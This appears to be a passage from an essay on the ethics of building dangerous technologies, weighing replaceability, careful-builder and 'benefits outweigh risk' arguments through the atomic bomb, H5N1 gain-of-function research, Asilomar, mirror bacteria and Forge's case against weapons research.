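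The plan's failure is weaker evidence for inevitability than it looks. One group's refusal was enough to defeat it, and the Germans acted on what that group printed. But the campaign was an attempt by a few individuals, in peacetime, to change the habits of a whole profession in two months. Scientists were much better at withholding results once they had a stronger reason. In autumn 1939 Chadwick kept his own calculation out of print, reasoning that if there was anything in it he ought to keep quiet, and if there was nothing it was not worth publishing. In 1940 American physicists set up a committee to hold back sensitive papers, and the journals cooperated.

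One result they withheld may have mattered a good deal. Fermi had found that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and Szilard pressed him not to publish. German physicists made their own measurement, got too high a figure for absorption, and relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came from a Norwegian plant that the Allies could attack. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the German work.

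Secrecy could also alert a rival. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed the reason, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project. Secrecy could delay a rival who was making his own mistakes, but it could not stop one who noticed the missing papers. Still, delay is what matters if the argument for building the bomb is that a particular enemy might build it first in a particular war.

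### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Even if the weapon is certain to be built, it does not follow that any particular person may help to build it. The chemist with the nerve agent must also claim that the ministry would fill her post with somebody equally good if she refused it. Her refusal would then change nothing, so accepting would do no harm. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to make modern AI possible, offered a version of this replaceability argument in 2023 and called it the normal excuse. It is closer to a justification, since it implies that taking the job was not wrong, even if it would be better for nobody to do such work.

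The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. Glover points out that the same reasoning would excuse working as a hired killer or running the gas chamber at a concentration camp, because somebody else can always be found to do it. Few people would accept the defence in those cases, but he thinks it is hard to say what is wrong with it, especially for consequentialists, who judge an act by the difference it makes to the outcome.

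Glover separates this argument from the claim, often confused with it, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every plate instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can tell himself that he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concludes that when many acts add up to a harm, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, however small. This answers a weapons scientist who says he was one of thousands, but not the chemist, who claims that her share of the harm would happen without her.

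Glover thinks the usual retort, "What if everybody did that?", fails. Following David Lyons, he says that a fair version of the question would have to describe the chemist's situation fully: what if every qualified scientist took such a job whenever another, equally qualified, would otherwise take it? The same number of weapons would be made, as she claimed. But her premise may be true partly because people accept her argument. The ministry can fill the post without her only because other candidates are willing, and some of them may be willing because they reason as she does.

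Glover puts more weight on side effects. The chemist could have done something more useful instead, while the person she displaces might not. If her colleagues respect her, taking the job makes such work look more acceptable, and refusing it on principle makes it look slightly less so. Refusing also lets her campaign against chemical weapons without looking like a hypocrite. And if she takes the job while privately disapproving of it, she may get used to deceiving people, or come to despise herself. These are good reasons to refuse in most cases, but Glover admits they may not always be enough. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might have little influence and a great deal to lose.

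The argument is also weaker for scientists who are hard to replace. Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which had once made the idea central to its advice, revised it in *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), where he says that a skilled job often stays empty when someone turns it down. Nuclear physicists must have been similarly hard to replace in 1940, when Chadwick was short of trained people and money. By 1944 this was probably no longer true of most posts at Los Alamos, and Rotblat's departure that year did not visibly delay the bomb. Secrecy also removes many of the side effects that Glover relies on. Rotblat later wrote that the authorities required him to keep his reasons to himself and that he let it be known he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his departure had little chance of influencing anyone.

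Two years before Glover, Bernard Williams used a similar case to argue against judging such choices by their consequences. George, a newly qualified chemist, is in poor health and cannot find work. His wife's job strains the family, and their small children are suffering for it. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, but George says he opposes such work. In the retelling in the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, the older man is not keen on it either, but he answers that it will go on whether or not George accepts. In Williams's original, he adds that the post would otherwise go to someone with no scruples, who would pursue the research more zealously. A utilitarian would apparently have to tell George to accept, since that would be better for his family and would slightly slow the research.

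Williams thinks this answer is wrong. According to Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), he has two connected objections. Utilitarianism makes George responsible for too much, including what a more zealous chemist would do in his place, and it is incompatible with integrity. George has built his life partly around commitments such as his opposition to chemical warfare, but utilitarianism treats them as one more item to add up and requires him to set them aside whenever, given what other people will do, that leads to a better outcome.

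Glover replies that a person can care too much about keeping his own hands clean, particularly when somebody else will suffer for it. He calls the opposing idea the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's statement that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover thinks we admire people who live by this principle and then wrongly assume that they must be making the right choice. He also doubts the distinction the principle depends on, between doing something bad and deliberately allowing somebody else to do it.

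Both have a point, and which is stronger depends on the case. If George's acceptance would really save lives, refusing to protect his integrity looks self-regarding. But in the ordinary case, where acceptance would change nothing, his refusal leads to no extra deaths and Glover's complaint doesn't apply. George then has a reason not to do the work, and his only reason to do it is his family's needs. Replaceability would show that taking the job is harmless, but not that it is good.

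According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover also worries that if many people believed an otherwise wrong act is permissible when it makes no difference, they would use the idea to excuse all sorts of bad behaviour. He allows that the principle might be correct but better kept quiet. A weapons scientist is badly placed to apply it because she has a salary and a career to gain from concluding that someone else would do the work.

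### The careful builder

The older chemist's remark about the zealous rival introduces a different argument. If George is merely replaceable, his refusal would make no difference, but if he would work more slowly or carefully than his replacement, his refusal would make things worse. Oppenheimer included an argument of this second kind among the motives he had heard at Los Alamos, all of which he thought he had offered himself at one time or another. Some people had felt that there was probably no place where the development of atomic weapons had a better chance of a reasonable outcome, and a smaller chance of disaster, than the United States. Sam Altman reasoned similarly in 2015 when he suggested to Elon Musk that somebody other than Google should build AI first.

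This careful-builder argument is easier to test with numbers, and those that follow are invented. Suppose that someone is certain to build a dangerous technology and that the danger depends on who leads. If the careful builder leads, the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent; if its rival leads, it is 20 per cent. A careful builder who stays out has no chance of leading, and one who joins has a 20 per cent chance. Staying out therefore leaves the risk at 20 per cent. Joining gives

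0.20 × 15% + 0.80 × 20% = 19%.

The gain is 1 percentage point, the 20-point increase in the chance of leading multiplied by the 5-point difference in risk. If the technology could kill millions of people, a gain of that size matters a great deal. But adding a competitor may also speed up the race, because the rival may hire faster, test less, or persuade its government that it must not wait. If the extra speed adds more than 1 point to the risk, joining has made the catastrophe more likely, even though the builder who joined is more careful.

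More generally, joining reduces the risk only if

(increase in the chance of leading) × (rival's risk − careful builder's risk) > risk added by the race.

The conclusion depends on the numbers assumed. If the careful builder's risk were 5 per cent and the rival's 40, the gain would be 7 points, enough to make quite a lot of racing tolerable. If the careful builder had to cut corners to keep up, raising its own risk from 15 to 18 per cent, the gain would shrink to 0.4 of a point. If it was wrong about being more careful, the gain would disappear and the added risk would remain. Builders are poor judges of whether they are more careful, since several competitors may each honestly believe they are the responsible one.

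The calculation also assumes that somebody will build the technology whatever happens. Suppose instead that staying out would leave a 10 per cent chance that nobody built it, and that joining would remove that chance. The risk from staying out would then be 0.90 × 20%, or 18 per cent, which is lower than the 19 per cent from joining. In this example, staying out is safer whenever it leaves more than a 5 per cent chance that the technology stays unbuilt. A small doubt about inevitability can therefore undo the argument.

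Nobody can measure these quantities for the atomic bomb, but the American project plainly sped up the Soviet one. David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes a small Soviet programme that began during the war, after spies had reported on the British and American work. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a committee under Beria that could claim almost any resource. The bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1949 was essentially a copy of the American plutonium bomb, whose design Klaus Fuchs and others had passed on from Los Alamos. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet scientists a year or two. That estimate leaves out the effect of Hiroshima, which proved that a bomb would work and gave Stalin an urgent reason to want one.

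Soviet physicists had calculated chain reactions before the war, and Flyorov asked for a bomb project without knowing any American secrets, so the Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb eventually. But the people who thought the United States was the safest place to develop the bomb did not consider what Soviet scientists would do once they knew of it. The United States was also less safe than they thought, because there were spies in the American project. The American lead did not bring the reasonable solution that Oppenheimer's colleagues had hoped for, since the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control in 1946.

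Even if the calculation favours joining, it may not settle the matter. In the example, a careful builder that succeeds in taking the lead would be running a project with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A consequentialist will say that this is better than the alternative and that this settles the question. Williams would say that it makes a difference whose project it is, and so would most of the people who might be killed and were never consulted.

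### Makers and users

A builder can also admit that he made the weapon but deny responsibility for its use, on the grounds that scientists find out what is possible and governments, which answer to the public, decide what to do about it. This is hard to reconcile with the replaceability argument. Blaming the general who gave the order assumes that responsibility depends on who did what, which a chemist treats as unimportant when he says that another chemist would have made the gas. Builders have nevertheless used both arguments, sometimes on the same occasion.

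The defence has a respectable basis. The physicists were unelected, so if they had refused to let an elected government have a weapon it wanted, or had told it how to use the weapon, they would have been making a political decision for everyone else because of their expertise in physics. Four of the most eminent took this view in June 1945. The month before, Secretary of War Henry Stimson had set up an Interim Committee of senior officials to advise on the bomb, and a panel of scientists advised the committee (OSTI, *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*). In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), Compton, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Fermi wrote that they had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised.

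They wrote this at the end of a two-page report that recommended using the bomb. They said that scientists disagreed and some wanted only a demonstration, but they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also recommended telling Russia, France and China about the work beforehand. Stimson's side had asked for their opinion, so giving it was not improper, but afterwards they could hardly claim that the decision to use the bomb was only for others to make.

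Whether a demonstration might have worked was also partly a technical question, so the panel had relevant competence. Wellerstein (2012) notes in *Martian perspectives* that the project's scientists put enormous effort into making the bombs deadlier and none into working out how one could end the war without bloodshed. The officials could not easily check a statement that no demonstration was feasible, so the panel's answer helped determine the decision, even if the decision formally belonged to others.

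A few weeks later Szilard was collecting signatures for a petition to the President, and he asked the physicist Edward Teller to circulate it at Los Alamos. Teller consulted Oppenheimer, who told him that people in Washington were already considering the question and that scientists should stay out of it. Oppenheimer had not stayed out of it himself, since he had signed the panel's report on 16 June. Teller then declined in a letter to Szilard, which Wellerstein dates to 2 July and *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request* (1945) dates to 4 July.

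In the letter, Teller said he had no hope of clearing his conscience, because the things they were working on were so terrible that no protest would save their souls. He had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him and did not claim to be doing his duty, but he would stop if Szilard convinced him that it was wrong. His main point, he wrote, was that "the accident that we worked out this dreadful thing" should not give scientists a voice in its use. He thought that responsibility must pass to the people as a whole, and that the scientists' task was to get the secrecy lifted so that people would know the facts.

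But Teller had just given his own opinion about use. He thought that no single weapon could be outlawed, that the only hope was to abolish war, and that using the bomb in combat might therefore be the best way to convince everyone that the next war would be fatal. He also expected the secrecy to end only when the military situation allowed it, so the people who were supposed to take over the responsibility could not have decided whether to bomb Hiroshima. Four years later he was among the most energetic campaigners for the hydrogen bomb.

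Teller changed his mind about part of this. In his memoirs, which Wellerstein quotes, he wrote that Szilard had been right that the makers of the bomb bore a special responsibility, and that Oppenheimer had been right that they knew too little about politics to have a valid opinion. He thought the scientists should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent the plan to Truman. That would have given the President another choice while respecting his authority.

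Szilard's petition respected that authority too. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) and 69 colleagues at the Chicago laboratory addressed Truman as the Commander-in-Chief, who would decide whether to use the bomb. They wrote that Germany's defeat had removed the danger of an atomic attack on the United States. They asked him not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, they asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities, including that of setting a precedent.

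Szilard answered Teller in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, though he sent it to colleagues generally. Many of them blamed individual Germans for not protesting against their government's crimes. The Germans' defence, that protest would have been useless, hardly seemed acceptable to him, even though they would have risked their lives and the scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors. Teller wanted responsibility to pass to the public, but Szilard pointed out that the public did not know there was anything to decide. He concluded that this increased the responsibility of the few who did. His argument is much stronger than Teller's on this point, because people cannot take responsibility for a decision that the law prevents them from hearing about.

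In a recollection on an Indiana University page, Szilard says he already knew that he could not dissuade the government from bombing Japanese cities, but wanted scientists to go on record against it on moral grounds. The petition did not reach Truman before Hiroshima. It made no difference to the outcome, but Szilard did not judge it by that standard. He was also a little too confident about the risks to the signers. Gene Dannen, who published the petition with its list of signers, found that officials had later sorted their names into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when each had left the project. He thinks it reasonable to conclude that the officials meant to retaliate.

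In November 1945 Oppenheimer offered his colleagues a grander version of the division of labour. He said the real reason they had built the bomb was that it was "an organic necessity", and that a scientist "cannot stop such a thing". Scientists, he said, believe it is good to find out how the world works and to give humanity as much power as possible to control it according to its own values.

But Rabi had declined to join Los Alamos and Rotblat had left it, and both were scientists. Los Alamos had also secretly given two bombs to the American armed forces, rather than handing its work to humanity as a whole. Oppenheimer was uneasy about this. In the same speech he attacked secrecy as contrary to what science is for, and objected to President Truman's insistence that the United States alone should be responsible for the weapon, since 140 million Americans shared the earth with two billion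 people. His defence is about what ought to happen to a discovery, and leaves out what happens when a government pays scientists to make a weapon and keeps the result.

### The ordinary duty to weigh harm

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who had won the Nobel Prize the year before, defended the division of labour more directly in *Scientists and Social Responsibility* (1947). He objected to the growing demand that scientists ensure their discoveries were used only for good. He said he would have to spend his life forecasting uses and lobbying in Washington, neither of which he was good at, and his scientific work would stop. He thought society could instead control the manufacture and sale of inventions. He also thought it unfair for society to impose this burden on unwilling scientists, which he said meant accepting "the right of the stupid to exploit the bright".

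Bridgman's argument is persuasive for a physicist who, like him, measures how materials behave under high pressure and cannot know what industry will do with the results. But during the war he also measured the compressibility of uranium and plutonium for the Manhattan Project, whose purpose was to build an atomic bomb. He had also tried to control who benefited from his research, announcing in *Science* in 1939 that he would no longer show his apparatus to citizens of totalitarian states or discuss his experiments with them. He could consistently reply that he had done this by choice and that he objected to compulsion, but he would then be conceding that a scientist can sometimes tell who will misuse his work and do something about it.

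Other scientists whose work was used in war have disagreed about their responsibility for its use. Louis Fieser, the Harvard chemist who led the invention of napalm, said during the Vietnam War that he had been working on a technical problem and that the morality of napalm's use was not his business. Arthur Galston, a plant biologist whose early research had helped others develop the defoliants used in Vietnam, held that a scientist who worries about the consequences of his work has to stay involved with it to the end. He and his colleagues campaigned against the spraying, and the United States stopped it in 1971. *The Franck Report* (1945), by a committee of Chicago scientists, had said that physicists could no longer disclaim responsibility for how their discoveries were used, as their predecessors had.

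The philosopher Heather Douglas answered Bridgman's position in a 2003 article on the moral responsibilities of scientists and developed her answer in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). She starts from the duty everyone has not to be reckless, which means knowingly running an unreasonable risk, or negligent, which means failing to notice a risk one should have noticed. Scientists also have professional duties, such as reporting data honestly, but Douglas argues that these do not cancel the general duty.

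Douglas sees two ways scientists might be excused from the general duty to consider the consequences of their work. Knowledge could be so valuable that its pursuit overrides everything else, but hardly anyone believes this, and we already forbid experiments that abuse human subjects. Alternatively, someone else could take on that duty for them, much as a defence lawyer can argue one side because a prosecutor argues the other and a judge presides. These overseers would need to understand the work in detail and be able to stop it at any time. Scientists who dislike interference, as Bridgman intensely did, would find this much worse than considering the consequences themselves. Douglas concludes that scientists cannot have both full autonomy and freedom from responsibility.

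The Manhattan Project did have overseers, as a defender might point out. General Groves controlled the laboratories, the Interim Committee considered the bomb's use, and the President could have cancelled the project. But their job was to get the bomb made and win the war, and on some questions they depended on what the scientists told them. Their oversight could greatly reduce the responsibility of junior chemists at Oak Ridge, who often did not know what the plant was for, but it could do little to reduce that of the four members of the scientific panel.

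Douglas asks scientists to consider only consequences they could reasonably foresee, so Chadwick is not to blame for discovering the neutron in 1932. She also asks them to weigh the harm, but she does not require them to refuse all work that might cause it. Rotblat spent the summer of 1939 arguing with himself about a German bomb, so he had weighed the harm before he began his experiments, and weighing it again led him to leave. The chemist in the nerve-agent laboratory could also weigh the harm and still take the post, but on Douglas's argument she could not leave the question to the ministry on the ground that she only makes the agent.

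## The danger must be studied, and the benefits outweigh it

Suppose the ministry has no hostile neighbour to fear, and the chemist makes a little nerve agent so that her colleagues can test gas masks and antidotes. She can still defend her work by arguing that somebody may release such an agent one day, that nobody can prepare for it without understanding it, that nobody can understand it without making some, and that a good laboratory can contain what it makes. Some AI developers make much the same argument about their own systems.

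The argument is strong in her case because a leaking flask of nerve agent may kill people in the building but will not multiply. A single escape of an airborne virus could harm people far from the laboratory, because the virus multiplies as it spreads. Scientists have argued over this defence most fiercely with bird flu.

### The bird flu experiments

In the early 2000s the H5N1 bird flu virus killed more than 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it. It rarely passed from one person to another, but researchers feared that it might evolve to do so. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the teams of Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka wanted to find the genetic changes that would let it spread among mammals, so that health officials could watch for them. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes how Fouchier's group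 altered H5N1 directly, while Kawaoka's combined it with an H1N1 flu virus. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both projects. People now call work that gives a microbe new abilities "gain-of-function" research, and the dispute is over the small part of it that could start a pandemic.

Before the papers came out, a US biosecurity advisory board asked the teams to hold them back, fearing that someone could use the details to make a weapon. In early 2012 an international group of flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments to allow time for discussion. The pause lasted more than eight months, and then the work resumed.

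Defenders of the H5N1 experiments expected the results to help officials identify threatening strains in birds and start on vaccines early. The experiments also showed that a few mutations were enough for the virus to spread between mammals through the air, which some experts had doubted. Scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later reported that they had sent teams to Cambodia after finding some of the same mutations in virus samples there.

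Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a physician who works on health security, were the most persistent critics. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), they supported nearly all research on dangerous microbes but thought these benefits small. They argued that a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus, and that the mutations from the ferret experiments did not reliably have the same effect even in other H5N1 strains. The flu virus that caused the 2009 pandemic lacked a mutation that officials treated as a warning sign. Nobody has identified a pandemic strain in advance, so nobody knows whether watching for these mutations improves the odds of doing so.

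They also thought that defenders should have compared these experiments with other flu research the same money could fund, which may also bring unexpected benefits without the danger. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, drew a similar test from the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments that followed the trial of Nazi doctors. An experiment that puts lives at risk must bring humanitarian benefits that outweigh the risk and that no safer method could deliver. The chemist passes if no harmless substitute will show whether a mask works. The flu researchers had a harder case to make, because vaccine research and the study of natural strains were obvious alternatives.

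Some evidence favours them. *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (2015) found that results in ferrets explained 66 per cent of the variation between flu subtypes in how readily they spread among people, which makes ferrets a useful guide. But researchers can test natural strains in ferrets without creating new ones, so the finding supports the animal model more than it supports the disputed experiments.

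### Two estimates of the risk

Lipsitch and Inglesby based their estimate on accident records. American laboratories working with dangerous agents at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had reported four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. In models, an infection with a contagious flu virus had a 5 to 60 per cent chance of spreading out of control. Multiplying the two gives a risk of between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent that a laboratory will start a pandemic in any one year.

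They then assumed that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38 per cent of seven billion people and kill 1 to 60 per cent of those infected, and estimated between 2 million and 1.4 billion deaths. The lower figure appears to be a mistake, since their own assumptions give about 17 million. By their estimate, each laboratory-year would cause an average of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths.

Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied in January 2015 that this ignored the precautions at his own laboratory in Rotterdam. He started from the same accident records, reduced the risk in steps, and estimated that an infection there would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, disputed almost every step.

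| Fouchier's reason for a lower risk | Cuts the risk by a factor of | Lipsitch and Inglesby's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections was with a virus, and ten people with access make up a small share of the 70,000 person-years on record | about 14 | No viral cases in 2,044 laboratory-years is still compatible with a rate of about 0.15 per cent; many people with access spend little time in the laboratory |
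| Airtight cabinets, experienced staff, work in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | about 3 | Vaccines may not work against a new strain, and the accident records already include vaccinated workers |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | The same objections apply, and somebody must notice the exposure |
| Vaccinated and treated staff give off less virus | 100 | Probably 5 to 8, and only if treatment is prompt |
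| Quarantine | 100 | The number is arbitrary, and people may not notice the infection in time |
| The viruses have adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | This contradicts the original reason for the experiments |

The product of these factors is about 40 million, roughly the ratio between the upper ends of the two estimates. Fouchier called his figures conservative but acknowledged that nobody had measured how well each precaution works and that he had assumed the factor of 10. He also acknowledged that the records cover laboratories at several biosafety levels, which makes accidents at level 3 look rarer than they are.

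The multiplication also wrongly assumes that the precautions fail independently. Antiviral drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing that a worker has been exposed. Suppose quarantine cuts the spread a hundredfold when staff know about an infection, but they miss one infection in ten. The average chance of spread is then 0.9 × 1/100 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.11, so quarantine reduces the risk only about ninefold. In three accidents at the CDC in 2014, staff sent out dangerous material that they believed was harmless or uncontaminated, and no precaution in the original laboratory could protect the people who received it. Fouchier gave the fair answer that, according to him, flu research had no known release in more than a century. But SARS escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental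 lab-acquired infections*.

The figure of 33 billion years is hard to take seriously as an estimate for a real building with real staff. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is also rough, and probably too high for a laboratory as careful as Fouchier's. Allowing only his factor of 10 for containment lowers the risk to between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent a year. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that a long study by the consultants Gryphon Scientific put the chance that all such work in the United States would accidentally cause a pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent a year. Both ranges are far closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure than to Fouchier's.

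Fouchier also argued that nature is much the greater danger, since flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years. That is a risk of about 3 per cent a year. But a large natural risk does not justify adding a small artificial one unless the research reduces the natural risk. If a laboratory adds 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk, and a pandemic it caused would be about as bad as a natural one, each year of its work must prevent between 0.3 and 3 per cent of the harm expected from natural pandemics in a year to break even. That isn't an absurd hope, particularly if the knowledge stays useful for decades, but nobody has shown a reduction of any size.

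In 2011 Fouchier called the virus he had adapted to ferrets "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but in 2015 he argued that such a virus would probably spread less well among people. He compared it with the many vaccine strains that became mild in humans after scientists had grown them in other animals or cells. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that if ferret results say little about people, the mutations are a poor warning sign. In their example, if one in four of the ferret strains were dangerous to humans, the risk would be a quarter of their estimate, but officials who relied on the mutations would be responding to a harmless strain three times out of four.

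That goes too far. If only one bird virus in a thousand is a real threat, a warning sign that is right a quarter of the time would be very valuable. Still, they are right that Fouchier can't both discount the ferret results when he estimates the risk and rely on them fully when he describes the benefits.

### From a pause to a ban

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more virulent or more contagious among mammals. The pause may have covered about 18 NIH projects. In 2017 the government replaced it with a review of individual projects, which let Kawaoka's group resume work in 2019. The Covid-19 pandemic then turned a technical dispute into a political one, because some people believed the virus had come from a laboratory.

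A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, most of a year after the deadline. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which includes making a microbe more contagious, changing which species it infects or reviving an extinct one, if the result could do serious harm to society. An independent panel will review borderline projects. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who has long campaigned against such work, reads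 the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*.

The ban has not ended the weighing of benefits. The policy's opening says that some research should not happen "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition calls for weighing possible medical benefits against the harm. The policy does not prohibit privately funded research, for which the government says it needs further legislation. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch fears the rules could be anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) thinks the ban will impede the response to outbreaks. About 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025 remain suspended, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the rules. About half concern tuberculosis,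 which spreads slowly and is treatable.

In August 2026 W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff defended gain-of-function research in the *Baltimore Sun* as necessary for fighting future pandemics. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson challenged them to name one case in which the dangerous kind had helped to develop a test, drug or vaccine. Defenders could cite the coronaviruses that researchers adapted to mice to test treatments. The 2014 pause covered some of this work until officials exempted it, and the two sides disagree about whether it counts as dangerous. Agencies have until mid-November 2026 to publish guidance on which research does.

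### The pause before Asilomar

Biologists had voluntarily paused research once before. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He put off the experiment after the scientist Robert Pollack telephoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria got out. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they understood the dangers better. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

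In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of the work but to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. Precautions would be stricter where the estimated danger was greater, and for some experiments scientists would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The fears proved largely unfounded, and within several years the authorities had relaxed the rules.

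Asilomar is a case of restraint, but it also supports the peacetime defence, since the scientists paused in order to find a safe way to continue. The pause delayed their work by a few months. Very little money was at stake, as Genentech, the first big company built on the new technique, did not exist until 1976. The scientists also believed they were not racing an enemy, which made restraint easy. They were partly wrong. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, where Ken Alibek later worked, partly to apply the new genetics to germ weapons. Had American officials known, they might have been much less willing to let the scientists pause.

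### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked their colleagues not to begin creating mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed it to be safe. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and life uses almost entirely one of them. Its proteins consist of "left-handed" amino acids, for example, and its DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. Chemists can make the opposite forms, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of these opposite forms and could reproduce.

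The 38 warned in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report, that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not infect it either. It would find less to eat than ordinary bacteria, but they thought a sufficiently robust one might still thrive. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds after doing the analysis. One was Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who stopped working towards a mirror cell. The group thought that the ability to make a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and wanted work on useful mirror molecules to continue.

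Since then the warning has won wide support. Ireland (2026) takes the title of *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* from the synthetic biologist John Glass, who told *Nature* in 2025 that nearly everyone agreed with that description. But Ireland also finds that preventing mirror life is proving difficult. The American policy of July 2026 counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal money cannot pay for it. Huxiu reports that no government has banned it by law and that scientists disagree about whether to do so now. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report, describes a strategy that the research organisation RAND proposed in July 2026 to keep anyone anywhere from making mirror life, and an international conference on the subject in Singapore on 28 September. It also reports doubts among British government advisers, who noted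 that the reversed structure that might hide a mirror bacterium from the immune system might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells.

Those doubts could become a reason to build a mirror bacterium, because nobody will know for certain how one behaves until somebody makes it. This is the peacetime defence again, but it is much weaker here than for flu. Scientists can learn a good deal without the organism by testing how immune systems and enzymes react to mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. H5N1 may also start to spread among people whether or not anyone studies it, but there is no sign that nature will ever produce a mirror bacterium, so people would probably need protection from one only if somebody built it.

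Berg and the mirror-life scientists came to see their own projects as the danger, whereas Fouchier and Kawaoka saw the danger in wild birds and their own flu research as protection against it. Restraint was also easier for Berg and the mirror-life scientists because they had no rival state to fear and little money at stake, and it would probably become harder if an army or a drug company took an interest in mirror organisms. But these conditions distinguish the cases less clearly, since Fouchier and Kawaoka had no rival state to fear either, and nobody stood to make a fortune from their viruses. Fouchier also had more to give up. He had already made his virus, and he declared in his 2015 letter that he worked in the field with European and American funding and held a flu-related patent. Adamala and her colleagues abandoned something that nobody yet knew how to make, and they could still work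 on mirror molecules.

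## Designing such weapons is wrong whatever the motive

Fouchier and Kawaoka could truthfully say that they did not make their viruses to hurt anyone, but a weapons designer cannot say the same of her work, even if she hopes nobody will ever fire the weapon. A weapon that could not hurt people would be useless. The philosopher John Forge argues from this that nobody should design weapons, whatever their reasons. He came to the subject through the bombing of Japan, which dismayed many of the physicists who had made the atomic bomb for another purpose, and he thinks the lesson applies to rifles and tanks as well.

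### Forge's argument

Forge has made the case in two books and several papers. Galliott and Forge (2021) also argue about it directly in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Jai Galliott, an ethicist at the University of New South Wales who has worked for military forces, defends weapons designers there. Forge's reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. The primary purpose of a weapon is to harm people, and weapons are the only things of which this is true.
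2. It is wrong to harm people without a justification, and it is also wrong to provide the means to harm them without one. The only justification is that doing so will prevent at least as much harm as it causes.
3. No weapon is inherently defensive. Whether it protects anyone depends on who has it and what they do with it.
4. Weapons research produces a design, which people can use to make any number of weapons, in other countries and long after the war that prompted it.
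5. A designer cannot know, or even guess, all the ways in which people will use her design.
6. She therefore cannot have good reason to believe that it will prevent as much harm as it causes.

Therefore weapons research is never justified.

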